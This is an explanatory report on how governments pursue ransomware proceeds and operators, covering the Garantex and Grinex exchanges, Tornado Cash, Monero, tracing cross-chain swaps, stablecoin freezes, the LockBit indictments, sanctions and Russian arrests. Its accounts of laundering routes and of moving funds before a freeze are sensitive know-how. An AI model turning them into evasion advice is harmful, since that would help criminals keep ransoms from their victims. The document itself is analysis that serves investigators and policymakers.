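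Garantex had plenty of warning about its customers. Some had registered under names such as "hacker" and "Drug". Between May 2019 and April 2022 an outside company gave about 15,000 deposits its highest risk score, and Garantex accepted 98 per cent of them. Its administrator Aleksej Besciokov noticed accounts that he thought were moving money for North Korean hackers, but the accounts stayed open for months afterwards.

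The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex in April 2022. Besciokov told a server company that he could no longer use American providers, but prosecutors say he kept renting servers from one. The sanctions required American exchanges to refuse Garantex's coins, which they could do only if they recognised its addresses. From early 2023 Garantex moved its working funds to new addresses every day, so lists of known addresses quickly went out of date.

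*Same Garantex, Different Sauce. "New" Russian Exchange Grinex Launched*, by the analysis company Global Ledger, estimates that Garantex still processed over $14.5 billion in 2024, and that licensed companies were the main destinations for the money. The sanctions made business more awkward for Garantex but did not cut it off from the legal market.

On 6 March 2025 American agents seized three of the exchange's domains, while German and Finnish police seized its servers. The Americans already had earlier copies of the servers, including the customer and accounting databases. They also froze more than $26 million with help from Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT. As with AudiA6, the amount frozen was small compared with the exchange's turnover.

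| | AudiA6 | Garantex |
|---|---|---|
| Amount processed | €336 million, 2022 to 2025 | $14.5 billion in 2024 |
| Average per day | €230,000 | $40 million |
| Frozen or seized | €778,000 | $26 million |
| Equivalent turnover | 3.4 days | 16 hours |

Indian police arrested Besciokov soon afterwards. His lawyer told ICIJ (2025), a network of investigative journalists, that Besciokov died of a heart attack in a Delhi jail on 31 August, before he could be tried. The other defendant, Mira Serda, remained free, and the US government offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

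Garantex's owners had evidently prepared for a closure. A new exchange, Grinex, was registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, more than two months before the seizure. In January Garantex began moving funds into A7A5, a new token pegged to the rouble, which Tether could not freeze. Within days of the seizure, Telegram channels linked to Garantex were promoting Grinex, whose website looked nearly identical. Customers with frozen balances received the same value in A7A5 and could redeem it at Grinex. The 2022 sanctions had given the owners almost three years' warning that the US government wanted to stop the exchange, which may have helped them prepare.

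### Did the customers only move?

Many of Garantex's customers quickly moved to Grinex. Global Ledger's *Grinex's Footprint in Global Exchanges* found that Grinex handled nearly $1 billion in USDT transactions within weeks. If that took four weeks, Grinex was already close to Garantex's 2024 average of about $280 million a week; if it took eight, Grinex had less than half that volume. The comparison is rough because the Garantex figure also includes other coins.

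Other customers went to Rapira, a rival exchange whose volume rose in March and again in April 2025. A third exchange, ABCEX, also grew in March but shrank in April. It had been about as busy in November 2024 as it was in March, so its growth may have had little to do with Garantex.

The Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, along with the issuer of A7A5 and several people behind Garantex. *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions* (Kirui, 2025) reports that the sanctions also covered six associated companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan. In April 2026 someone stole about $15 million from Grinex's users, and the exchange suspended operations after only 13 months in business.

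Grinex blamed foreign intelligence services for the theft but gave no evidence, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia-Linked Crypto Exchange Grinex Says Lost Over $13Mln in Cyberattack* (2026). In *Sanctioned Russian Exchange Grinex and Kyrgyzstani Exchange TokenSpot Hit*, TRM Labs judges that outsiders probably carried out the theft, partly because the thieves took money from both large and small wallets and from a second exchange. TRM could not confirm who they were, so the theft can't count as a government success.

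24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from July, reported a 96 per cent fall in trading of the A7A5 token and attributed it to sanctions. Even so, the US Treasury designated A7, the wider payment network connected to the token, as a transnational criminal organisation in October 2026, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026). A7's operators claim that more than $90 billion passed through the network in 2025.

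The claim that closing a service only moves its customers therefore mostly holds for the first few weeks after Garantex closed. It is less convincing over a longer period, because the owners lost money, customer records and a senior administrator, and their replacement, Grinex, lasted little more than a year. The case also doesn't show what happens to ransoms, because the published volumes don't separate ransomware groups' money from that of the many Russians who used the two exchanges to get around sanctions. Those other customers gave the owners a strong reason to rebuild, which a launderer serving only criminals might not have had.

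### Tornado Cash

The American authorities faced Tornado Cash, a mixer that no company ran. It is a set of programs launched on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. A user deposits a fixed amount and later withdraws it to a new address by proving mathematically that he made one of the deposits, without revealing which. No employee handles the coins or keeps a list of who withdrew what. Not even the developers can change the core programs.

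The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying it had laundered $7 billion. That total seems to include a lot of lawful money, since a study cited by Wu and Bear estimated that about 70 per cent of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit. A US appeals court later ruled that unchangeable programs like Tornado Cash's are not "property" that the Treasury can block. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of its founders of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money-laundering charges.

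The sanctions greatly reduced use of Tornado Cash while they lasted. Wu and Bear found that daily transactions on its main version fell by 97 per cent. The share of depositors whose coins came from custodial exchanges fell from about 14 per cent to under 3, which suggests that law-abiding users were especially likely to leave. The programs kept running throughout the sanctions, because there was no server that police could seize to stop them. Another study that Wu and Bear cite found that attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78 per cent of Ethereum-related security incidents up to mid-2025. Most of these were not ransomware cases, and a group paid in bitcoin would first have to swap its coins to use an Ethereum mixer.

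## Privacy coins, currency swaps and frozen stablecoins

A criminal who receives a ransom in bitcoin can swap it for Monero, a "privacy coin" whose blockchain hides who pays whom and how much. He can also swap it for a stablecoin, a token pegged to a currency, usually the dollar. Swaps make the money harder to follow, but a stablecoin also gives investigators an opportunity, because the company that issues it can often freeze it.

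### What Monero hides

Monero uses three methods to hide the addresses and amounts that Bitcoin's blockchain makes public. The sender's wallet mixes the coin it is spending with decoys from earlier transactions, and a "ring signature" proves that the sender owns one of these coins without showing which. The wallet also creates a new address for each payment, which only the receiver can recognise as theirs. Finally, it encrypts the amount in a form that lets other computers check that the payment creates no new money.

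Clustering, which groups Bitcoin addresses by owner, therefore has little data to use. In Monero's early years researchers could often narrow down the possible senders, but *ART* (2025) reports that those methods no longer work and that newer ones have limited success and need a lot of computing power. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026) reviews research that is more encouraging for investigators. It shows that privacy coins often give less anonymity than their design suggests, because wallets choose decoys unevenly and some users move money in regular patterns. Such findings can give police a lead, but a list of possible senders would rarely be enough to seize anything.

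Monero's blockchain still shows roughly when each transaction took place. Internet traffic can sometimes reveal which computer sent a payment, as *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* (2026) demonstrated on the live network.

Investigators usually have a better chance of tracing money where it enters or leaves Monero. If a criminal swaps a bitcoin ransom for Monero, the bitcoin side of the swap is public, and the company that handled it may know who the customer was. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) argues that governments can control cryptocurrency mainly at such entry and exit points. It also claims that nobody can ever freeze a blockchain account, which is true of bitcoin in a personal wallet but not of most stablecoins.

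### Matching the two sides of a swap

An instant exchange swaps one cryptocurrency for another, usually within minutes. The customer sends bitcoin to an address that the service provides. The service then pays the customer from its own funds on another blockchain, for example in ether on Ethereum. Neither blockchain records a connection between the two payments. But a service usually makes one payout for each deposit, and the amounts differ only by the exchange rate and the fee, according to *SoK*, a survey of research on such swaps (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

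Analysts first have to find the swap service's addresses, which they can do by making small swaps themselves. They then look for a payout that came soon after the deposit and had almost the same value. *LOCARD* (2026) uses the same limits on time and value to work back from a payout to the deposit.

Suppose somebody swaps $50,000 of bitcoin at a service that charges up to 3 per cent and pays out within half an hour. An analyst tracing the money would look for payouts worth $48,500 to $50,000 in the 30 minutes after the deposit. If the service made 200 other payouts in that time and 1 per cent of them happened to fall in this range, the analyst would find two false matches as well as the real one. Large ransoms are easier to trace than small ones because few customers swap as much as $2 million at once, so a swap of that size would probably have fewer false matches.

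Bridges are easier to trace than instant exchanges. A bridge uses linked programs on two blockchains to move tokens between them, and many bridges write the same identification number on both sides. Zheng and colleagues collected these success rates:

| Service | Year of study | Share of transactions matched |
|---|---|---|
| Instant exchanges | 2024 | 80.8 to 91.9% |
| 13 bridges, mostly with identification numbers | 2024 | 99.8% |
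| Three bridges, without using such numbers | 2025 | 95.95% |
| Withdrawals from Polygon to Ethereum | 2025 | 67.55 to 92.78% |

The Polygon result was low for one type of token because the bridge did not label its withdrawals clearly. Users also chose when to complete a withdrawal, so researchers had to search a window of about six days instead of 24 minutes. The rates are not strictly comparable because each study defined a successful match differently.

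The instant-exchange figure is probably the most relevant to ransoms, since most of the bridge data covers Ethereum and similar blockchains rather than Bitcoin. It is also hard to check, because the researchers described their data as open but, according to Zheng and colleagues, gave no link to it. Even if the figure is right, an analyst with an 81 to 92 per cent chance of matching each swap would follow a criminal through three in a row only 53 to 78 per cent of the time.

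This method also fails when one side of the swap is in Monero, because the analyst can't see the amount there. Investigators then need the service's own records. The instant exchange ShapeShift once published its swaps, and in 2019 researchers used them to connect 1.38 million pairs of transactions. But ShapeShift's identity checks drove away the customers police most wanted to identify. A later study found that addresses linked to hacking and phishing made their last swaps the day before the checks began.

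### Why criminals still ask for bitcoin

Leaked chats show that some LockBit affiliates preferred Monero and offered victims a discount for paying in it, though they still accepted bitcoin.

Ransomware groups accept bitcoin mainly because victims can get it more easily than Monero. A company that has never owned cryptocurrency may have to buy millions of dollars' worth within days. Monero's market is much smaller than bitcoin's and some exchanges won't trade it, so a large purchase takes longer and may push up the price. A group that accepted only Monero would lose ransoms from victims who were willing to pay but could not buy enough in time.

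Insurers and professional negotiators have their own reasons to resist paying in Monero. They could break the law by paying a sanctioned group, and they can check a bitcoin address for links to such a group before paying. A new bitcoin address has no history to check, but a Monero address reveals even less. Bitcoin also leaves a public record that insurers can use to confirm the payment and police can use to trace it.

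How far this still holds in 2026 is less certain, because LockBit's leaked records end in April 2025. The laundering service AudiA6 was still accepting bitcoin in April 2026. This suggests bitcoin remained common among criminals, but it doesn't show what share of ransoms was paid in bitcoin.

### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

The two largest stablecoins are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Each runs on a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) explains that the program includes a blacklist controlled by the issuer. Once the issuer adds an address, the program rejects transfers of that stablecoin from it. The owner still has the private key but can no longer use it to spend the tokens. Any bitcoin or ether the owner holds is unaffected.

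On 9 November 2026 Tether blocked five Ethereum addresses holding a total of $24.35 million in one batch of transactions, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue the same number at another address. This lets police recover money without the suspect's key, and may be why an American warrant specified "the equivalent value" of some USDT rather than the tokens themselves.

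Police, courts and regulators can all ask a stablecoin issuer to freeze funds. In April 2026 Tether froze $344 million at two addresses after receiving information from the US government, as FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026) reports. Private researchers can also alert the issuer, which decides whether to act.

The largest test of stablecoin freezes so far came on 29 October 2026, when thieves, probably North Korean, took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes from 4:05 p.m. New York time. The security researcher Taylor Monahan contacted Tether at 4:38 p.m., and Tether and its fellow issuer Circle began freezing tokens less than half an hour later, according to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026). Tether froze about $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million.

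Binance reported on 3 November that it and others had frozen or intercepted $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of what the thieves took. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) estimates that the thieves still hold about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer could freeze. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told EconoTimes that recovering that money depends on finding it at exchanges in time. The issuers acted quickly, but the theft was unusually large and visible, and a hospital that reports a ransom payment may have to wait longer for help.

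The published totals cover all kinds of crime, not just ransomware. A 2025 study cited in *StableAML* (2026) found that issuers had frozen over $4 billion in USDT and more than $1 billion in USDC. Tether's total was $4.4 billion in April 2026 and more than $7 billion by November, according to a Korean news report by 채 (2026), *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다*. The Binance theft accounts for about 60 per cent of that increase, so the totals are a poor measure of how many ordinary cases freezing solves.

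### Money that leaves before the freeze

A freeze is a blockchain transaction and takes effect only when the network processes it. With USDT, an employee submits the freeze and others then have to approve it, which can add a delay. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined freezes on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025 and found that 7.3 per cent of the blocked USDT addresses and 18.7 per cent of the USDC addresses were already empty. Including addresses that held less than $1,000 raises the figures to about 20 and 24 per cent.

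Wu and colleagues found only nine cases in which owners moved out a large part of their money in the last four minutes or so before a freeze, though the median amount was $3.8 million. Owners moved far more between roughly one day and 88 days before a freeze, taking $1.55 billion in USDT out of 517 addresses. This exceeds the $1.41 billion in USDT that Tether froze across the whole sample.

Wu and colleagues call these earlier transfers evasion, but some were probably ordinary spending by people who did not expect a freeze. Money that passed through two of the addresses may also have been counted twice. So the $1.55 billion probably overstates how much money Tether let escape by acting too slowly.

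Exchanges that follow anti-money-laundering rules, where police could still reach the money, received $309 million from the blocked addresses, while mixers and swap services without identity checks received $40 million. Most of the remaining money went to addresses that the researchers could not identify.

### Mistakes and due process

Freezes can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Daodu gives the example of someone who unknowingly accepts stolen tokens in a private trade and then has his own address blocked. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, reports that Tether has removed only 3.6 per cent of addresses from its blacklist. This could mean that Tether makes few mistakes or that they are hard to correct. Wu and colleagues left out 102 of 341 blocked USDC addresses, apparently because Circle had later unblocked them. Some of those freezes may have been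 tests rather than mistakes.

A stablecoin issuer can freeze money without a public hearing, and its terms of service often allow this. *Whitepaper（Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk）* (2026) notes that Tether's terms permit freezes for its own risk control as well as for legal reasons. Of the 2,113 addresses in Wu and colleagues' final sample, 41 were on the US sanctions list, another 139 appeared in public court records, and a further 461 behaved like phishing accounts. The other 70 per cent had no public explanation. Police may have made confidential requests in many of these cases, but outsiders can't check.

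In April 2026, customers of the trading platform Drift complained that Circle had watched thieves move stolen USDC without freezing it. Fortune (2026) reported that Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, replied that freezing money at a private company's discretion would create a "moral quandary", and that Circle acted only on instructions from police or courts. Six months later, Circle announced its Binance freeze 40 minutes after Monahan's warning. It said it was cooperating with law enforcement, but did not make clear whether officials had asked for the freeze first.

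Tether says USDT should not be a safe haven for criminals. In November 2026 it formed a task force with Chainalysis and the blockchain TRON to freeze suspicious USDT before anyone reports a crime. The task force had no verified results when it was announced. Freezing funds earlier would leave criminals less time to move them, but it would also mean freezing people's money on weaker evidence.

A temporary freeze followed by a court decision would meet some of these concerns, because police could stop the money quickly and the owner could then challenge the evidence. But the challenge would have to come before the issuer destroys the frozen coins. EMM Legal reports that Tether permanently destroyed more than half of all frozen USDT in 2025.

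### Bitcoin, Monero and stablecoins compared

| | Bitcoin | Monero | USDT or USDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Anyone can see addresses and amounts | The blockchain hides sender, receiver and amount | Anyone can see addresses and amounts |
| Control | Police need the private key or a cooperative exchange | Police need the same, but have more trouble finding the coins | The issuer can freeze tokens in a personal wallet |
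| Ease of buying | Easy, even in large amounts | Harder in large amounts | Easy |
| Ease of spending | Usually requires an exchange, and the price can fall first | Often requires a swap into another coin | Holds its value in dollars, but cash still requires a buyer |

A dollar-pegged stablecoin would have protected Colonial's attacker from the fall in bitcoin's price, but an issuer such as Tether or Circle could have frozen it without finding his private key.

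## Identifying operators, then charging and sanctioning them

When police can't reach a ransomware group's money, they can still go after the group's operators. Investigators usually know them only by nicknames. Once they find a suspect's real name, governments can bring charges, impose sanctions and offer a reward, even if the suspect stays in a safe haven. In May 2024 the United States took all three steps against Dmitry Khoroshev, whom it accuses of leading LockBit, and Britain and Australia also sanctioned him.

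### From a nickname to a name

A criminal who wants a reputation has to keep the same nickname for years. He uses it to open accounts, and each account leaves traces such as an email address, a payment or a login record. Investigators look for a trace that also appears in his ordinary life.

The most detailed public example concerns Rostislav Panev, a programmer living in Israel. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Rostislav Panev* (2024), investigators obtained private messages in which LockBit's account on a criminal forum told another user that the builder in the panel urgently needed finishing. That user had given other forum members his handle on an encrypted messaging service. On three days in 2021, somebody used the handle within 14 minutes of activity on Panev's iCloud account and from the same internet address, which was different each day. One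 match might only mean that two people shared a network, but three matches at different addresses are much harder to explain as coincidence.

Investigators also followed the money. When a Utah company paid LockBit about $1.19 million in November 2021, 20 per cent of it moved the same day to a group of addresses that they attributed to LockBit's developers. From June 2022 these addresses paid out about $5,000 every two weeks, and later $10,000 a month, apparently through mixers. Soon after each payment, a nearly identical amount reached an exchange account that held a copy of Panev's driving licence. The first three payments looked like this:

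| Payment sent | Bitcoins sent | Bitcoins received | Difference | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2022 | 0.2381 | 0.2361 | 0.9% | 12 hours |
| 1 July 2022 | 0.2597 | 0.2573 | 0.9% | 4 hours |
| 15 July 2022 | 0.2452 | 0.2428 | 1.0% | 29 hours |

The difference was probably the mixer's fee. The account received about 30 such transfers, worth at least $230,000 in total. Any one of them could have been a coincidence, but regular salary payments are hard to hide with a mixer.

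In August 2024 Israeli police searched Panev's home. On his computer they found passwords for LockBit's panel, a store of its source code and the email account behind the forum nickname. American investigators used the passwords to log in to all three. Panev then admitted in interviews that LockBit had paid him to write code, though he said he had not realised at first that the work was illegal. The search turned a good circumstantial case into a very strong one, but police can't carry out such a search when the suspect lives in Russia.

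Criminals sometimes expose themselves or each other. Meurs and colleagues describe how internal disputes led to leaks of private chats from the groups Conti and Yanluowang. They also describe an interview in which a man known as Wazawaka gave details of attacks by the group Babuk that only the attacker could have known. American prosecutors have charged a Russian, Mikhail Matveev, under that nickname. Members who have been caught can also inform on others. Two LockBit affiliates have pleaded guilty in the United States, but the public court papers don't show whether they named anyone.

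### The case against Khoroshev

Khoroshev was 31 and lived in Voronezh, Russia, when prosecutors unsealed his indictment on 7 May 2024. They allege that he created LockBit, ran it from September 2019 and received at least $100 million as his share of the ransoms, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*. The complaint against Panev puts Khoroshev's share at $500 million, probably by mistake, because LockBit's victims paid roughly that much in total and he took 20 per cent.

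Two of the 26 counts are for conspiracy, one to commit computer crime and extortion and one to commit wire fraud. The other 24 are eight counts each of damaging computers, extortion over stolen data and extortion over the damage. They probably cover eight attacks, each charged as three offences, since prosecutors later charged Panev that way. The maximum penalty of 185 years in prison is the sum of the maximums for all the counts, and real sentences can be far shorter. *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Artem Stryzhak received 70 months for attacks using Hive and Nefilim ransomware.

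The US government has not explained how it identified Khoroshev. Krebs on Security (2024) tried to retrace the connection, starting from an email address that the US Treasury published with the sanctions. Somebody had used this address to register a website about fabrics in Khoroshev's name. The phone number in that registration led to a second website, which sold wooden staircases. An email account at the second site shared a password with another email address, which somebody had used to open more than a dozen accounts on Russian crime forums under the nickname NeroWolfe. Somebody had also used that address to open a social media profile in Khoroshev's name.

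NeroWolfe sold malware, so this is good evidence that Khoroshev was once a malware author, but it doesn't show that he led LockBit. NeroWolfe disappeared in 2016, and Krebs found no obvious link to Putinkrab, the nickname prosecutors say Khoroshev used to advertise ransomware in 2019.

LockBitSupp, the group's spokesman, denied that he was Khoroshev. "I feel sorry for the real Dmitry," he wrote, according to The Record's *In interview, LockbitSupp says authorities outed the wrong guy*. When the interviewers asked for proof, he said he had no way to convince the whole world. His denial is weak evidence, because he would have said the same if the police were right. Other people may also have used the name. According to the complaint against Panev, "one or more individuals" spoke for LockBit, and Khoroshev was the main one.

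If the governments identified the wrong man, he would find it hard to clear his name. He could contest the charges in an American court, but he would risk arrest by going there. The Treasury published his street address, passport number and tax number, and within hours amateur investigators had found his bank accounts and more than a dozen credit card accounts. Nobody could make that information private again. Governments therefore have good reason to wait for several independent links before they name someone, even though waiting gives the group more time.

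### How each measure affects a person out of reach

A suspect under indictment risks arrest and extradition to the United States if he travels abroad. In November 2026 Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh accused of extorting American schools and hospitals, appeared in a Tennessee court after being extradited from Italy, according to the US Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026). But a suspect who stays in his own country may avoid trial indefinitely. By September 2024 American prosecutors had charged seven people over LockBit, and four, including Khoroshev, were still at large.

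British prosecutors don't charge foreign hackers unless they have a reasonable chance of putting them on trial, so Britain relies on sanctions to name them. Officials and specialists explained this at a February 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a British defence think tank. *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*, by MacColl, Mott and Saiz Erausquin, summarises what the 35 participants said.

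Sanctions freeze a person's assets in the sanctioning country and ban people there from paying him. A Russian criminal may own nothing in Britain or the United States, so the main effect comes from the ban on payments. An operator usually takes a share of every ransom, so a victim who pays any of his affiliates may be paying him too. Sanctioning one man can therefore make a whole group "unpayable". Exchanges and other companies may also drop a sanctioned customer to protect themselves, as RUSI found in later work on state-backed hackers.

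Governments also sanction people who supply ransomware groups. In February 2025 Britain sanctioned the Russian hosting firm ZServers, six of its members and its British front company, according to *UK targets Russian cybercrime with new sanctions* (2025), by the law firm Harneys. In July 2026 the United States, in coordination with Britain, sanctioned an internet privacy service, its administrator and a man who sold tools for disguising malware, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

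A reward gives a suspect's associates a reason to betray him. The US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to Khoroshev's arrest. At $10,000 a month, Panev would have needed 83 years to earn that much. But an associate can collect this reward only if Khoroshev is arrested, which is unlikely while he stays in Russia. An earlier offer of up to $10 million for identifying LockBit's leaders was easier to earn, since an associate only had to name them.

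It is hard to tell whether reward offers work, because police and informants both have reasons to keep a payment secret. The US government continues to make them. *United States Offers $10 Million Reward for Three Russian Hackers* (Morales, 2026) reports a July offer for information on the whereabouts of three people from St Petersburg, whom the government accuses of managing servers used in ransomware attacks. The government has also offered $11 million for one of Stryzhak's alleged accomplices.

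Publicity can also make a suspect's life at home more dangerous. Rivals and corrupt officials now know where to find Khoroshev, who allegedly made $100 million, and the Russian tax authorities have his tax number. The U.S. Department of Justice also alleges that he contacted police after they seized LockBit's servers and offered his services in exchange for the identities of his competitors, writing, "Give me the names of my enemies." LockBitSupp said the claim that he had dealt with police was a bluff meant to ruin his reputation. The claim would be useful to the police even if nobody could prove it, since few criminals want to work with a possible informer.

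### Sanctions that arrive late

On 9 February 2023, Britain and the United States jointly sanctioned seven members of Conti and Trickbot, which governments treated as one criminal group. ITPro's *Ryuk, Conti ransomware members hit with UK sanctions in latest crackdown* lists their names, including Vitaliy Kovalev. The group had attacked at least 149 people and businesses in Britain, but the Conti brand had already closed in 2022.

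Such delays are common. Meurs and colleagues examined five cases of sanctions up to March 2024 and found that in four of them the group had already stopped operating or changed its name. Sanctions came a month after REvil stopped and more than a year after Babuk did. On average, they came about two years after a group listed its first victim, when its leak site had typically been closed for seven months. Five cases are too few for a reliable average, but the delay makes sense because identifying a person takes longer than finding a website.

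Late sanctions can still matter because they apply to a person even if he starts working under a new name, but victims see only the new name. After the United States sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019, its members stopped running their own ransomware and became affiliates of other services, which made it harder for victims to know whom they were paying. MacColl and colleagues' workshop could not establish whether this greatly reduced the group's income.

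Khoroshev's case was different because LockBit was still active when governments sanctioned him. Its income then fell sharply, but police had taken over its site only three months before the sanctions, so nobody can say how much each contributed. One workshop participant argued that leading members of Conti, Evil Corp and LockBit had never regained their influence. That described LockBit fairly well in early 2025 but less well a year later, after the group had partly recovered.

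Most participants agreed that sanctions had increased distrust among criminals and made it harder for the people named to profit. They had useful experience of negotiations and payments but could not separate the effect of sanctions from that of arrests, hacking and the groups' own quarrels. Some thought sanctions had also helped break up the large groups. The breakup may be worse for individual victims, because small groups and lone attackers are less likely to supply a working decryptor and more willing to make very aggressive threats.

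### The cost to victims

Critics object that sanctions punish victims a second time. A company that can't restore its files may have to choose between closing and risking a penalty for paying. It must make reasonable efforts to find out whether the money might reach a sanctioned person, although criminals hide their names. The companies that arrange ransom payments compare the wallet address, the malware's code, the chat accounts and the wording of the ransom note with what they know about sanctioned people. The results are often inconclusive, and workshop participants compared the decision to "rolling the dice".

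To limit the harm, governments usually sanction individuals rather than whole kinds of ransomware, which leaves victims some freedom to pay. Britain also treats a report to the authorities as a mitigating factor if a victim pays a sanctioned criminal. By February 2025 no regulator had fined or censured anyone for a ransom payment that broke sanctions. Participants said victims still feared penalties, and several welcomed the delay from the checks because it made victims reconsider paying.

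The vague rules favour victims with less careful advisers. One participant's firm refused to arrange a payment because it believed part of the money would go to a sanctioned person. The client found another firm, which made the payment. Clearer guidance would reduce this inequality, though it might also show criminals how to make a payment look safe.

The harm sanctions do to a victim depends on what the ransom would buy. A hospital with no backups may badly need a decryption key. A company that wants stolen data deleted loses much less if it can't pay, because it can't check that the criminals actually delete the data. The objection is therefore strongest for the shrinking number of victims who can't restore their own systems.

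Some victims don't know that they are paying criminals. *Florida ransomware recovery CEO indicted for allegedly paying hacker ransoms* (Greig, 2026) describes Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar, who co-founded a data recovery company in Florida and told customers that he had tools to decrypt their files. Prosecutors say he secretly paid the ransoms and charged the customers more than he had paid. In June 2026, FBI agents tested him by posing as both a ransomware group and its victim. A grand jury in Rhode Island indicted him for defrauding victims (US Department of Justice, *Colombian National Indicted in Scheme to Defraud Victims of Ransomware Attacks*, 2026). MacColl and colleagues mention earlier reports of other firms that disguised ransom payments as technical help. Such firms' customers can't check for sanctions because they believe that nobody is paying a ransom.

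## Arresting suspects whom their own country shelters

Police can arrest a suspect whose own country shelters him only if that country stops protecting him or he goes somewhere that will hand him over. Russia has arrested a few ransomware suspects, for reasons that outsiders still dispute. Police elsewhere have caught others at borders or in the foreign cities where they lived.

### What makes a safe haven

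Russia's constitution forbids the government to extradite Russian citizens. This ban alone doesn't make Russia a safe haven. Ukraine's constitution has a similar rule, but Ukrainian police still arrest ransomware suspects, including the five they accused of using Hive. Ukraine can also extradite foreigners. In July 2025 it extradited Karen Vardanyan, an Armenian member of the Ryuk group whom police had arrested in Kyiv, to the United States, as Greig reports in *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million* (2026).

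A safe haven also declines to prosecute suspects itself. Russian law forbids hacking, but the authorities rarely open a case when all the victims are abroad. Many ransomware groups therefore forbid attacks on Russia and other former Soviet countries. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study by the cyber-intelligence company Recorded Future, reports that since May 2024 operators have also blocked attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. Moscow is on good terms with these governments, so an operator who attacked one of their countries could lose his protection.

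### Controlled impunity in Russia

Recorded Future calls the Russian system "controlled impunity". It argues that since 2023 the authorities have gone from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them, protecting the useful ones and arresting some of the others.

Conti is Recorded Future's main example of a protected ransomware group. Leaked chats suggest that some members worked for Russian intelligence. One of them, known as Professor, supplied a list for the military intelligence agency to review and knew that his contacts in the foreign intelligence service wanted information about COVID-19. He may also have been paying those contacts to avoid arrest. German authorities say Vitaliy Kovalev led Conti. In a leaked chat, another criminal claimed that Kovalev had links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. German police announced in May 2025 that he was on the EU's most-wanted list,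 but Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against him by that autumn.

Russian authorities have treated money launderers less leniently. About a week after the United States sanctioned the exchange Cryptex in September 2024, Russia's Investigative Committee said it had arrested nearly 100 people connected with Cryptex and a related payment service, and had seized roubles worth $16 million. Recorded Future doubts that anyone could prepare such a large operation in a week. It suspects that investigators had been watching Cryptex for some time and acted when foreign pressure made the exchange a liability. In April 2025 Russian police arrested two heads of the hosting firm Aeza, whose customers included ransomware groups, but the case concerned an online drug market that served Russians.

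This theory is hard to disprove because Recorded Future infers that a criminal is useful to the state partly because nobody has arrested him. The Conti chats are separate evidence, but criminals may exaggerate their connections to impress each other. Rivalry between agencies could also explain some of the pattern. Some Conti members thought that the intelligence services tolerated ransomware while the police sided with the Americans. Cryptex may have come to the attention of an agency that didn't tolerate it.

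### The REvil trials and the arrest of Matveev

After the FSB detained 14 alleged REvil members in January 2022, prosecutors took eight of them to court. The main charge was handling stolen payment-card data, not extortion.

In October 2024, four members received prison sentences of between four and a half and six years. The other four pleaded guilty, and in June 2025 a St Petersburg court gave them five years each but released them because of the time they had already spent in detention. Crooke (2025), in *Crackdowns and takedowns*, reports that the first four received several years in prison. Recorded Future instead describes suspended sentences, but may be referring to the second group.

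The sentences were lenient compared with the more than 13 years an American judge gave Yaroslav Vasinskyi, the REvil affiliate who attacked Kaseya, but not compared with the two years American courts gave Vardanyan or the four they gave a Conti developer.

In late November 2024 Russian authorities also arrested Mikhail Matveev and accused him of writing ransomware. The United States had already charged him over attacks with LockBit, Hive and Babuk. He was reportedly soon free on bail, and American prosecutors still listed him as at large the following March. The outcome of the Russian case is unclear.

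### Why Russia arrests some of them

Russian police may sometimes enforce the law in earnest. Other criminals seem to have thought so, because when members of the ransomware group Black Basta learned of another REvil-related arrest in November 2023, they wiped the wallets and other data they had shared with the arrested man. Real prison terms also support this view, though prosecutors who wanted to punish ransomware would presumably have charged the REvil members with it.

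Russia's first REvil arrests, made weeks before it invaded Ukraine, look more like bargaining with the United States, and cooperation between the two countries collapsed after the invasion. But if the suspects had been only a bargaining chip, Russia would have had little reason to detain them for years afterwards and then convict them.

Some of the arrests look more like discipline. That explains the Aeza case well, since the company's managers had drawn attention to a drug market inside Russia. Matveev had given interviews about his attacks and become one of the best-known Russian hackers, which may have made him an embarrassment. But discipline is a guess in his case, since the authorities never explained why they acted 18 months after the American charges became public.

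These motives can coexist. The FSB may have arrested REvil's members to please Washington, and the courts may then have handled the case like any other. Under all three readings, investigators abroad can ask Russia to act, but they can't predict whether it will or what charges it will bring.

### How an arrest abroad works

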